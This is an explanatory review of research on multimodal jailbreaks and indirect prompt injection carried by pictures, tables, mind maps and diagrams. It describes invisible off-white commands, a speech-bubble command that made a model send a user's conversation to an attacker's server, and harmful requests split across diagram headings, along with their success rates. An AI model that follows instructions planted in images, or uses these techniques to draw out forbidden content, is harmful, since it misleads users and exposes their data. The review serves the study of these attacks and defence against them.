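# Tables, mind maps and diagrams as carriers of hidden instructions in multimodal AI models

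## What it means for a diagram to carry a hidden instruction

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input, and it reads any words in those images. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, describes showing OpenAI's GPT-4V a photograph of a giant pumpkin on a set of scales and asking how big it was. The model took the answer, 2,749 pounds, from the digital display. If the words in a picture are an instruction, the model may follow them much as it would follow a typed prompt.

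A structured image is a picture whose layout shows how its words relate. Tables do this with cells, mind maps with branches and flowcharts with arrows. A radial diagram, or sunburst diagram, arranges entries in rings or sectors around a central topic. In a recipe table, the reader has to follow the number 200 along its row to "sugar" and its column to "grams" to know what it means. A structured image can convey an instruction in the same way, through the arrangement of its words, without containing a sentence that states it.

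Two kinds of protection are meant to prevent harmful answers to harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train it further on example answers, and on people's ratings of its own answers, until it declines harmful requests. A safety filter is a separate check outside the model that blocks or flags inputs or outputs. An attacker who faces both must evade the outside defence and also draw an unsafe response from the model, which is how *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of attacks in plain text, defines the attacker's aim.

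An attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, and a person or another model judges which responses count as successes. Studies define an attempt differently, which can change the rate substantially. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of forbidden requests typeset as pictures. In the conference version, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) tried each question five times and counted a success if any of the five answers gave the forbidden content. Under that rule, a model that gives forbidden content on 20% of independent tries scores about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

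### Who writes the instruction

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) observes that people often conflate two situations in which instructions reach models through pictures. The two situations differ in who writes the instruction, who is harmed by it and whose authority the writer abuses.

In a jailbreak, the writer is the user, who wants something the model's safety rules forbid and reworks the request until the model complies. Gong and colleagues count a disguised request as a jailbreak only if the model is more likely to give a useful answer to it than to the same request typed plainly. Their attacker is an ordinary user who has no access to the model's internals and only a single turn of conversation. They include the user who means no harm but pushes a model for guidance on a serious decision without considering that it might mislead. In many jailbreaks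 it is unclear who the victim is, according to *Beware EviLLM* (2026); it may be a stranger, the public or the user.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants a command in content that a model processes for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea when most known attacks were by individuals on their own copy of a chatbot. It pointed out that once a model fetches web pages or reads email, a stranger can give it instructions without direct access to the user's chat. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The recruiter gets a false score, and the other candidates are not judged fairly.

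The cases differ most sharply in whether the instruction comes from a source with authority. Developers rank the sources whose instructions a model may follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, puts root-level safety rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the application's developer and then the user. Images, quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates it to them. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarise several vendors' documents and find that uploaded files also rank lowest. A command in a stranger's CV therefore has no authority of its own and works only if the model treats it as the recruiter's. Security specialists call a program that misuses its privileges on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) applies the term to models,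 which receive instructions and data in one stream with no enforced boundary and resolve conflicts through learned behaviour. David C argues that models are "inherently confusable", so good design can limit the damage but may never remove the weakness.

In a jailbreak, the user has some authority over the model, but not enough for what they want. A user may tell a model to complete a diagram, and the model should normally do so, but a jailbreaker uses that permission to obtain something that a higher rule forbids. Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injection in how the picture relates to the typed prompt. Gong and colleagues describe prompt injection through images as a "power struggle" between the words in the picture and the typed prompt, whereas in their own attack the two work together, with the typed prompt directing the model to the task in the picture. As a defence, the rule "take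 no orders from images" would therefore be incomplete even if a model followed it perfectly. The model would ignore the command planted in the CV, but it could still complete the jailbreaker's diagram, because that order comes from the user.

Published titles do not always follow this distinction. *Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* (2025) concerns a user who draws a mind map to get forbidden content, which is a jailbreak in the sense used here. Damianakis and Psounis attribute part of the confusion to how the terms are defined. A jailbreak is usually defined by its target, the model's safety training, and prompt injection by its method, overriding a trusted instruction, so some attacks meet both definitions. Prompt injection can also be direct, meaning that a user overrides the instructions of the application's developer, for example to extract a confidential system prompt. This need not involve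 harmful content.

### Three senses of "hidden"

A person may not see an instruction in a picture, a filter may not detect it, or the model may not recognise it as a request. Any of these can be true without the others.

The best-known invisible instruction dates from October 2023, when Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square to GPT-4V and asked what it said. Willison reports that the square contained off-white text directing the model to say it didn't know and then mention a sale at a cosmetics shop, which it did. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* notes that people cannot see such text. Daniel Feldman tried a similar trick on an image of a CV. Greshake and colleagues had already found that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat.

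Invisible instructions are mostly useful to third parties, since a user who draws a diagram has no reason to hide its contents from himself. Even third parties do not always need to hide a command, because a visible one is enough if nobody reads the image before the model does. Another image in Willison's collection had plain black letters on white telling the model to stop describing the picture and say hello, and GPT-4V obeyed them instead of the user. In a third image, by Johann Rehberger, the command appeared in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles, and the model sent a summary of the user's conversation to a server that Rehberger controlled.

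Whether a filter detects a hidden instruction depends on which inputs it checks. A filter that checks only the typed prompt can't detect words in an image. Text extraction (OCR) software can turn those words into plain text for the filter to check, but the extracted text may lose the lines and cells that connected them.

An unrecognised request is one that the model reads in full and answers, although it would have refused the same request in typed form. The clearest case comes from *Models as Lego Builders* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which split a harmful request into a central topic and a set of labels, each harmless-looking on its own. The model reassembled the meaning while completing the diagram. The word "unrecognised" may be too strong, because a test that compares the typed and pictured versions can't show whether the model failed to register the request or registered it and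 complied anyway.

A mind map of a school garden illustrates the separation. The central bubble is labelled "School garden", and four branches lead from it to "Beds", "Tools", "Compost" and "Watering". Three branches end in short notes, such as "two spades, one rake" under "Tools", but the "Watering" branch ends in an empty box. A teacher uploads the picture, types "Please complete the diagram" and gets back a watering plan.

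Every word in this picture is large and legible, and a colleague looking over the teacher's shoulder would know at once what the box was for. Yet neither the picture nor the typed prompt contains a sentence asking for a watering plan. A filter on the typed prompt gets four words that would suit any unfinished diagram, and one that extracts the labels gets a list of gardening terms with no verb or question. The request becomes clear only when a reader connects "Watering" to "School garden", notices the gap and takes the typed prompt to refer to it. The model makes these connections during an ordinary task, and it never receives the kind of explicit request that refusal training taught it to weigh.

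The garden example contains nothing a model should refuse, so it shows only that a request can take the form of a diagram. Finding out whether models miss a harmful request in that form requires an experiment that compares the diagram with a typed version of the same request.

### From handwritten labels to diagrams

Written words misled image classifiers before models could follow written commands. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches pictures to descriptions. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, an example reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. The note gave no instruction, but the word affected the classification more than the fruit did. In *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI called such tricks typographic attacks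 and remarked that they needed only pen and paper. The weakness has persisted. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark on which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Dyslexify* (2025) proposes switching off the internal components of CLIP that pass written words on to the final classification. This improved performance on pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. The method suits applications that don't need to read text, so it is unsuitable for models that read tables.

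*FigStep*, first posted in November 2023, a month after the white-on-white image, is the starting point for the work on diagrams. Gong and colleagues chose ten forbidden topics and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, generate 50 questions on each. They typeset the 500 questions as pictures, paired each with a neutral typed prompt, tested six open models, and read all 66,000 responses themselves. The average attack success rate was 44.8% for the typed questions and 82.5% for the pictures, but the results varied between models. A version of MiniGPT-4 rarely refused even the typed questions, so its rate was 83.4% for those and 85.2% for the pictures. CogVLM scored only 8.2% on typed questions, largely because it malfunctioned and kept replying that the image contained no information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%.

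One version of MiniGPT-4 was built on Llama 2, a language model with strict refusal training. On seven of the ten topics, it answered about 5% of the typed questions and 77% of those shown as pictures. Gong and colleagues concluded that training the model to refuse typed requests had not taught it to refuse requests written in pictures.

Flowcharts followed in July 2024, when Zou, Li and Chen tested 70 hand-drawn ones in *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak* and reported success rates of 92.8% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4V. For the same 70 requests, flowcharts from an image generator reached only 17.1% on GPT-4o, which they attributed to a poorer match between picture and request. They did not test typed versions of the requests, so the 92.8% doesn't show how much the drawing added. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in 2023 and 2024, so the figures from those years are more useful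 for explaining how the field arrived at its questions than for describing current risk.

*FC-Attack* automated the drawing of flowcharts in February 2025, and the mind-map study appeared in the journal *Electronics* that May. In June 2026, Li and colleagues presented their tests of mind maps, tables and radial diagrams at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The method had changed since *FigStep*, which wrote the forbidden request in the picture as a legible phrase that text extraction could in principle recover and a filter could block. Li and colleagues split the request across labels that look harmless individually, so that much of its meaning depends on the layout and on how the model fills in the gaps.

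## How a model reads words laid out in a picture

A multimodal model receives a mind map as a grid of pixels. Before it can read the word "Watering" or connect it to "School garden", it has to turn those pixels into vectors that its language model can process. Designs differ in detail, but publicly described models follow much the same steps. They resize the image, cut it into blocks, turn the blocks into vectors and process those vectors together with the typed prompt.

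### From pixels to visual tokens

Claude first scales down images that exceed either of two limits, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. One limit is on the length of the image's longest side, and the other is on its number of visual tokens, the vectors that each stand for one small block of the image inside the model. These limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for older ones.

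Shrinking an image can make its text harder to read. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels and would need 2,145 tokens. An older model receives it at 924 by 1,307 pixels, so ten-point type shrinks from about 18 pixels to about 16. Newer models receive the page at full size. Larger images can shrink much more. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 by 6,000 image for GPT-5.6 takes 35,344 blocks at its original resolution, which is over the limit. The "high" detail setting reduces it to 2,500 blocks and makes the lettering nearly three quarters shorter.

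The model then works in blocks. In current Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and Anthropic gives the cost of an image as

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ visual tokens.

The brackets mean "round up", because Claude pads the right and bottom edges to fill the last blocks. If the school garden mind map is 896 pixels wide and 672 high, it has 896 / 28 = 32 columns and 672 / 28 = 24 rows of blocks, or 32 × 24 = 768 visual tokens. The picture is within even the older limits and divides exactly into blocks, so it needs no shrinking or padding.

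Block sizes vary between models. *Better Supervised Fine-tuning for VQA* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, cuts the image into 14-pixel patches and groups them in fours, which also gives 28-pixel blocks. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, uses 16-pixel patches, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). Its blocks therefore measure 32 pixels, and the same mind map takes 28 × 21 = 588 tokens.

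The grid is laid over the image regardless of where words begin and end. If "Watering" is 64 pixels wide, it spans three or four 28-pixel blocks, and a single block may hold the end of one letter and the start of the next.

### From visual tokens to words

An image encoder is a neural network that turns each patch of the picture into a vector. It then updates the vectors through attention, which mixes into each one a weighted share of the others. After several layers, the vector for a patch containing "ter" also reflects the letters on either side.

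A second, much smaller network converts the result into vectors that the language model can process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which this network compresses each group of four patch vectors into one visual token. The token is as long as the vector for a typed word, which is 2,048 numbers in the smallest Qwen3-VL. The vectors for typed words come from a lookup table instead of the picture, but the same layers of the language model process them and the visual tokens.

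Vectors of equal length don't necessarily have comparable meanings, so developers must train the parts to work together. The Qwen team first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the small network between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. It then trained all the parts together on trillions more tokens. The training data included about 30 million in-house samples for text recognition, and millions of documents paired with markup that recorded their layout. This trained the model to turn a picture of a table into code that records its contents, rows and columns.

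Researchers have traced some of this reading to particular attention heads, units within a layer that each compute their own pattern of attention. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) examined the heads responsible for reading text in four models and found that they could also put into words the general meaning of parts of an image without text. These models therefore seem to use some of the same components to read text and to describe pictures.

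### How the model recovers rows and branches

Many models record each token's position by rotating the vectors used in attention. The attention score between tokens i and j is then

score(i, j) = qᵢᵀ R(pⱼ − pᵢ) kⱼ / √d,

where the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are vectors computed from the two tokens, d is their length, and R is a rotation that depends only on the difference between the positions pᵢ and pⱼ. A higher score means that token i takes in more from token j.

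In ordinary text, a position is a single number. The Qwen models use three numbers, for time, height and width. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains that for typed words all three are equal and increase together, so the scheme reduces to ordinary word order. Within a still picture, time stays fixed while height and width follow each block's row and column.

In the recipe table, the number 200 has a height difference of zero from the word "sugar" and a width difference of zero from its heading, "grams". An attention head that gives more weight to small height differences can connect a cell to its row label, and one that gives more weight to small width differences can connect it to its column heading. Real cells cover several blocks, so the match is approximate. This arithmetic shows only that a model could find rows and columns this way, and particular models may also use other cues.

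A mind map is harder, because "Watering" can sit anywhere around the centre and only a line joins the two. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, looked for such connections inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They drew diagrams of five lettered shapes joined by arrows, and trained simple classifiers to detect properties of the diagram from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers could detect a shape's colour from the blocks near that shape. They had difficulty detecting properties of the arrows from any single vector in the image encoder, but did much better in the language model, at the words of the question that named the two shapes. The model apparently gathers the evidence for a connection when it processes a question about it.

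A typed prompt such as "Please complete the diagram" names no branch, so the gathering might happen as the model writes each branch's name in its answer. This is a guess, because Yoshida and colleagues asked only specific questions. Their model also failed to use some of what it had encoded. The classifiers could detect an arrow's direction and the existence of a path of several steps in the model's internal vectors, but the model scored only 53.9% and 55.9% on questions about them, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 81.2% on whether two shapes were connected.

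Besides the lines in a diagram, a model can use the wording and position of labels to judge what is connected. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) attributes models' poor recognition of lines to reliance on these cues. An image encoder trained on diagrams in which neither cue revealed the connections outperformed the original CLIP on all three of the paper's tests. If the hypothesis is right, a model may attach "two spades, one rake" to "Tools" because the words fit, whether or not it has followed the line.

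### One stream for pictured and typed words

*Counting Circuits* (2026) describes the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, as a "visual tokenizer" whose output the language model processes alongside text tokens. This is why a picture can instruct a model. The language model learned from text to answer questions and carry out requests, and it can do the same with a sentence in a picture once the vectors for that sentence have a similar meaning to those for the same sentence as text.

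Visual tokens have grid positions, and many models put special markers around an image, so the model has some evidence that the words came from a picture. This evidence doesn't show whether the user wants the model to act on them. A student who photographs a homework question wants the model to treat the words as its task, but a recruiter who uploads a CV doesn't. The visual tokens have the same form in both cases, so the model has to use context and its training to infer what the user wants.

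Human readers also use typography to tell a heading from a footnote or a quotation from the main text. Models perceive little of it. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that transcribe text almost perfectly. The researchers rendered 250 short texts in 26 fonts and asked multiple-choice questions about the font, size, style and colour of each. Thirteen models identified the colour at least 89% of the time. The best model scored 33.6% on style (bold or italic), where guessing gives 25%, and the models mostly answered "regular" whatever the picture showed.

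In another test by Zhou and colleagues, the pictured words named a different font from the one used. All the Qwen models' accuracy in identifying the font fell to 6.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 15 fonts, and the researchers concluded that what the text said had overridden how it looked. They did not test commands, but the result suggests that italics would do little to mark a sentence as a quotation. Colour would be easier for a model to detect, but whoever plants a command also chooses its colour.

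### Pictured questions compared with typed ones

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measure reading most directly in *VISTA-Bench*. They gave more than 30 models 1,500 mostly multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, presenting each question once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words. A thousand of the questions were about a photograph or other image, which the models received separately in both conditions. The other 500 had no separate image, so the models had only the words to work from.

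| Model | Correct, typed (%) | Correct, pictured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 |

Model size doesn't predict the gap between typed and pictured questions. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small model, lost almost nothing, while the largest InternVL model lost 13.7 points. The gap also grew as tasks got harder. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on questions about what an image showed and 15.7 on those that also required specialist knowledge. The models with the smallest gaps handle pictured questions nearly as well as typed ones. However, these were ordinary questions, and a model can read a pictured command correctly without following it.

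To find out how much of the gap came from misreading, Liu and colleagues converted the pictures back into typed text with extraction software. Qwen3-VL-8B had scored 59.1% on the original typed questions and 52.3% on the pictures. With text from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a recent system, it scored 56.0%, which suggests that misreading caused about half of the loss. Liu and colleagues take the remaining 3.1 points as evidence that models handle pictured language differently even when they recognize the words correctly. But errors by the extraction software could explain those points equally well, since the questions include formulas and code. With text from Tesseract, a much older program, the model scored only 33.2%, so it read the pictures far better than Tesseract did. A safety filter that relies on such software could therefore miss text that the model can read.

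### Tables and diagrams

Models read plain sentences in a picture more easily than text arranged in a table or diagram. *TABVERSE* (2026) compared identical tables as code and as pictures, and models often did better with the code, especially HTML, which marks rows and cells explicitly. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 3,000 problems, with the tables for each problem drawn in ten ways. In the web-page style, GPT-5.4 answered 73.6% correctly when it had to reply without reasoning first. It scored 68.9% on long tables and 61.3% on problems that involved several tables.

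Calculation errors may explain much of that shortfall. GPT-5.4 solved 93.6% of the easy problems and 47.0% of the hard ones. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 86.0%, while the ordinary version, which answers directly, scored 43.8%. Changes in style, such as making a table look like a spreadsheet instead of a web page, made little difference. Models did worse when a table was split into separate pieces or made to look like a phone photograph. Yang and colleagues traced these errors more to misaligned cells than to misread words. Scores also fell when the question was inside the picture.

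Real tables are harder for models to read than drawn ones. *WildTableBench* (2026) tested 21 models with 928 questions about 402 table images from the web, and only one model answered more than half correctly. Most of the errors came from finding the right cell or recognising its contents. *CoReTab* (2026) found a similar pattern in its own system, attributing 72 wrong answers to cell extraction and 22 to arithmetic. The extraction errors were attributed mainly to small text in large tables and difficult layouts.

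Researchers score a diagram's labels and connections separately, and models do much worse on the connections. The usual measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of real items that the model found. Chen, Yan and colleagues introduced *MindBench*, a set of tests on mind maps, in 2024, complaining that existing benchmarks measured little beyond text and simple layout. *FlowExtract* (2026) cites an evaluation on 13,858 flowcharts in which models of the GPT-4V generation read the text fairly well but scored below 30% on connections.

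Newer models have closed much of that gap. *TopoAgent* (2026) tested GPT-4o on web-like diagrams with arrows, and it scored 93.3% on labels and 32.8% on connections. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on diagrams from the same collection. GPT-5.6 scored 80.3% on connections and Claude Opus 5 scored 81.2%. Their own benchmark has 1,200 test diagrams of six kinds, including workflows, food webs and circuits. On that benchmark, both models found about 97% of the labels by the same measure, but GPT-5.6 scored 81.1% on connections and Opus 5 scored 70.4%.

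Complexity mattered most. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4% at recovering connections in simple diagrams and 76.8% in difficult ones, which have more elements and more crossing lines. Arrow direction, which the small Qwen model could not handle, made almost no difference to GPT-5.6. Guo and colleagues did not include mind maps or radial diagrams. A mind map is a tree whose branches rarely need to cross, so it probably belongs with their simpler diagrams.

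### Which failures would stop an instruction

Small type and low resolution are the most likely to stop an instruction altogether because they damage the words themselves. Anthropic warns that shrinking an image or compressing it heavily can make text hard to read. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends sending dense scans and images with tiny labels at their original resolution. Type has to be very small before a model can't read it, though. In *VISTA-Bench*, 9-point lettering widened the gap between GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's scores on typed and pictured questions from 3.1 to 7.7 points, so the model could still use most of what it read. Lettering that imitated brush handwriting widened the gap to 9.2 points.

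A model misreads some letters in type just above the legibility threshold, but it may correct them from context. The threshold also varies between models. Fine print that is shrunk before it reaches an older Claude model reaches a newer one at full size, so a planted command that had no effect last year might work after an upgrade.

Radial diagrams often have text set at an angle in their sectors, so a model's ability to read rotated labels matters. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with rotated images, but the benchmarks don't measure how often models misread rotated labels. Yang and colleagues combined tilt with speckle, blurring and watermarks, and Zhou and colleagues rotated their text to test font recognition. Rotation would more likely garble one entry than make the whole request unreadable, since the labels near the horizontal stay readable.

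Crossing lines in a mind map don't obscure the words, but they make it harder to tell which labels are connected. A model would still read a complete command inside one bubble correctly, but it may misread a request split across several labels by attaching an entry to the wrong branch. The equivalent mistake in a recipe table is to match an amount to the ingredient one row down, such as assigning 200 grams to the salt, and still produce a recipe. If the labels suggest their own grouping, as "Beds", "Compost" and "Watering" do around "School garden", a model could recover the request even if it missed some of the lines.

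## Why a model fills in a blank cell or branch

In a completion task, a user gives a model a picture of a table or diagram and types a request to fill in one or more blank entries. The picture supplies a topic and some headings. Most such tasks are routine, such as finishing a meeting agenda or adding missing quantities to a recipe table.

In the school garden map, the word "Watering" asks for nothing by itself. If the centre of the map read "Racehorses", the same empty box would ask how much horses should drink. If the centre stayed the same and the heading became "Costs", the box would ask for a budget. The topic settles what the answer is about, and the heading settles what kind of information belongs in it. In mathematical notation, the heading works like a function and the topic like its argument:

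Watering(School garden) = ?

The whole table or diagram conveys the request, so no single label states it. The model also needs the typed prompt to fill in the blank. *Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* reports that models given only a mind map analysed the picture instead of completing it.

Models can infer a good deal about a blank from its surroundings. Guo, Huang and Fang (2026) tested this in *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* by covering a piece of text in each of 2,771 harmless samples, including web pages, charts and academic papers, and asking models to restore it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64 out of 100 on short items such as years and names, and 32 on paragraphs. The best models often did better on table cells than on ordinary text, perhaps because a cell's row and column limit what it can contain.

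Many of the wrong answers were plausible. In a drawing of a grain store, the hidden label on the roof was "HATCH", and two of the best models suggested "VENT" and "AIR OUT". Each gap in this test had only one correct answer, whereas any sensible watering plan would complete the garden map. A model can therefore complete a diagram with guesses that fit its theme, which is easier than recovering its original labels.

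### A forbidden request as an unfinished branch

*Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* tested whether models would also complete a branch containing a forbidden request. The researchers drew mind maps with several finished branches and one unfinished branch, which had the forbidden request as its heading but no notes. In the typed prompt, they told the model to complete that branch using a finished one as an example. They wrote the request in the image in readable words, without splitting it up or disguising it.

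The researchers tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a beta version of Grok 3. They took their requests from two public datasets. One had been used to test ArtPrompt, an attack that draws sensitive words as pictures made of keyboard characters. The other, HarmfulQA, contains questions about physical violence, misinformation and other harms. The researchers tried each attack three times, and people scored the responses against OpenAI's usage policy. A response counted as a success only if its harmful content matched what the attacker wanted. An answer that didn't address the request counted as a misunderstanding.

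None of the models refused a mind map. The attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases and failed only when a model misunderstood the request. The best of the other attacks, ArtPrompt, reached 30.5%. Models often accepted ArtPrompt's requests, but they misread the drawn words and answered a different question. On average, its success rate was 35 percentage points below the share of requests the models did not refuse.

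In some of the mind map's misunderstandings, the request was to write a misleading article or blog post, and the model gave an outline of guidelines for writing the piece instead of the piece itself. A mind map is filled in with short notes under headings, so the format that got the model to answer also limited what the answer could be.

In the same study, plainly typed requests never succeeded against GPT-4o or Gemini, and neither did an existing attack that put the request in a picture without a mind map. These models could therefore recognise and refuse such requests, and something about the mind-map task changed their response. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the mind map came with finished branches and a long typed prompt that the researchers had revised after seeing refusals and off-target answers. The 90% measures how well the whole combination worked after that tuning.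 A blank branch with a simple "Please complete the diagram" might succeed much less often.

It is also not entirely clear how the study counted the three tries in its rate. Its formula divides harmful results by all responses, which suggests that each try counted separately. If one success in three tries was enough, as one in five was for *FigStep*, the rate per try would be only about 54%.

### A forbidden request split across headings

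Li and colleagues based their attack on slot filling, a standard language-processing task that sorts parts of a sentence into named categories called slots. A program given "Add 200 grams of sugar" would record sugar as the ingredient, 200 as the amount and grams as the unit. Li and colleagues reversed the task by giving the model a topic and the slot names and asking it to supply the values. Giving a model a recipe table with a blank cell in the "sugar" row and "Amount" column is the same kind of request.

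They had a language model split each forbidden request into a topic and headings, then added harmless headings on the same topic. They drew the result as a mind map, table or radial diagram and paired it with a fixed typed prompt asking for the entries. In their own examples, the topic often openly names a dangerous subject, and in one example a heading names the harm as well. But the diagrams consistently lack a sentence that asks for instructions.

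The main test used 216 requests from the AdvBench-M dataset and 350 from SafeBench, the question set that Gong and colleagues wrote for *FigStep*. Each request was tried once with each model and layout. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a guard model, which is trained to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It agreed with human labels on 83% of a small sample. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent.

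| Model | AdvBench-M: mind map | AdvBench-M: table | AdvBench-M: radial | SafeBench: mind map | SafeBench: table | SafeBench: radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.9 | 73.6 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 59.3 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 56.9 |
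| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.4 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 74.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 87.0 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 70.9 | 60.6 |

When Li and colleagues made the same requests plainly, at most 2.3% succeeded in every case except InternVL3-9B on SafeBench, where 16.3% did.

The model generally mattered more than the layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about half of the harmful diagrams in every format, while the two small open models completed most of them. Layout made a noticeable difference in a few cases, such as InternVL3-9B's 14-point gap between mind maps and radial diagrams on SafeBench, but no layout was consistently the most effective. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues put identical headings for 70 requests into five layouts, including a tree and a pyramid. Between 45 and 50 requests succeeded in each layout, and a difference of five out of 70 could easily be chance. These similar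 results are consistent with the request lying in the relation between topic and heading, which all five layouts express.

These models are now old. Both studies used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by April 2026 Guo, Huang and Fang were testing GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusal behaviour can also change quickly between versions of the same model. *Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* cites an earlier test in which the May 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 65% of harmful requests written in Base64 (a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits), while the November version answered 15%. The success rates for diagrams may have gone out of date just as quickly.

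### How completion fails

In a test of 70 requests on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 65.7% (46 requests) and a refusal rate of 7.1% (5 requests). The model answered the other 19 requests, which make up most of the failed attempts, without giving what the judge counted as harmful content.

Li and colleagues describe two kinds of failure but don't give a count for each. The first is semantic drift: a long or complex request loses its meaning when it is cut into headings. Suppose the teacher wants a watering rota for August, when the school is closed and only two parents have keys. A map with "School garden" in the centre and branches for "Watering" and "Volunteers" leaves out the month, the closure and the keys. The model will complete it with general advice that is no use to the teacher. A harmful request can become vague or harmless in the same way.

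In the second kind of failure, the model recognises the sensitive topic while working on the diagram, then refuses or gives a general educational answer instead of the details. Li and colleagues saw this mainly with requests about severe crimes or extreme violence, and in models with stronger safety training, such as GPT-4o. A model can therefore still recognise a request that has been split up, at least when the topic is alarming enough.

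### Four explanations and a rival

The success rates don't show why these models filled in harmful blanks. Li and colleagues attribute it to inverted slot filling. They argue that models have a strong bias towards supplying values for named categories, and do so without recognising the overall intent when each category looks harmless. Results were similar across layouts, and a typed outline with no picture also succeeded about half the time, which fits this account. But a habit of filling slots doesn't explain why the models didn't refuse. To write a relevant entry, a model has to combine the heading with the topic, which gives it everything it needs to recognise the request. Success rates can't show whether it recognises the request too late to refuse or answers anyway.

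*Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* emphasises imitation as the explanation. The finished branches give the model examples of an entry, and it produces another of the same kind. Part of this is supported by a problem the researchers had to fix by changing the typed prompt, which was that models often expanded the example branch instead of completing the empty one. Guo, Huang and Fang saw something similar in harmless documents, where weaker models filled the gap by copying nearby text. Finished entries clearly influence what a model writes, but neither observation shows that they make it less likely to refuse. They can't be essential to the attack, because Li and colleagues succeeded with the entries under every heading left blank. The mind-map study doesn't report removing the finished branches, which would have tested the idea directly.

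Both teams also suggest that the task draws the model's attention away from the harm. The mind-map researchers offer this only as an interpretation, while Li and colleagues tested it indirectly by varying the number of harmless headings. GPT-4o completed 48 of 70 harmful diagrams with such headings and 41 without them, and it was more likely to refuse outright on the riskiest topics when they were absent. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, distraction may not be the cause, because extra headings also make a diagram look more like a general overview of its subject. A warning to check images for harmful content reduced the attack's success but didn't stop it, so inattention is probably not the whole explanation.

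Neither team measured attention inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) did so for typed requests. Its attack makes a model reason at length about harmless puzzles before it reaches a harmful instruction. As the reasoning grew longer, an internal signal associated with refusal weakened for harmful instructions but stayed comparatively stable for harmless ones. The researchers also examined whether attention moved from the harmful words to the puzzle, and altered the attention heads involved to test their role in refusal. This makes dilution a credible mechanism for long texts. A mind map with a few labels contains far less harmless material, so the result may not apply to it.

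The fourth explanation is that models associate diagrams with education. Mind maps began as learning aids, and *Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* suggests that a model may treat one as schoolwork and relax its safety rules. The evidence is mixed. Models often responded to the mind maps in an educational way, but this kept their answers general and safe, and the researchers had to revise the typed prompt to get harmful ones.

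*DeflectBench* (2026) found the same combination in a milder setting. It used typed prompts to ask four models for arguments containing logical fallacies. Two models refused about a third of the direct requests, and the other two refused none. When the requests had an educational framing, all four models refused almost none, but between 89% and 99% of the answers labelled the fallacy. An educational framing can therefore make a model more willing to answer and also make the answer safer.

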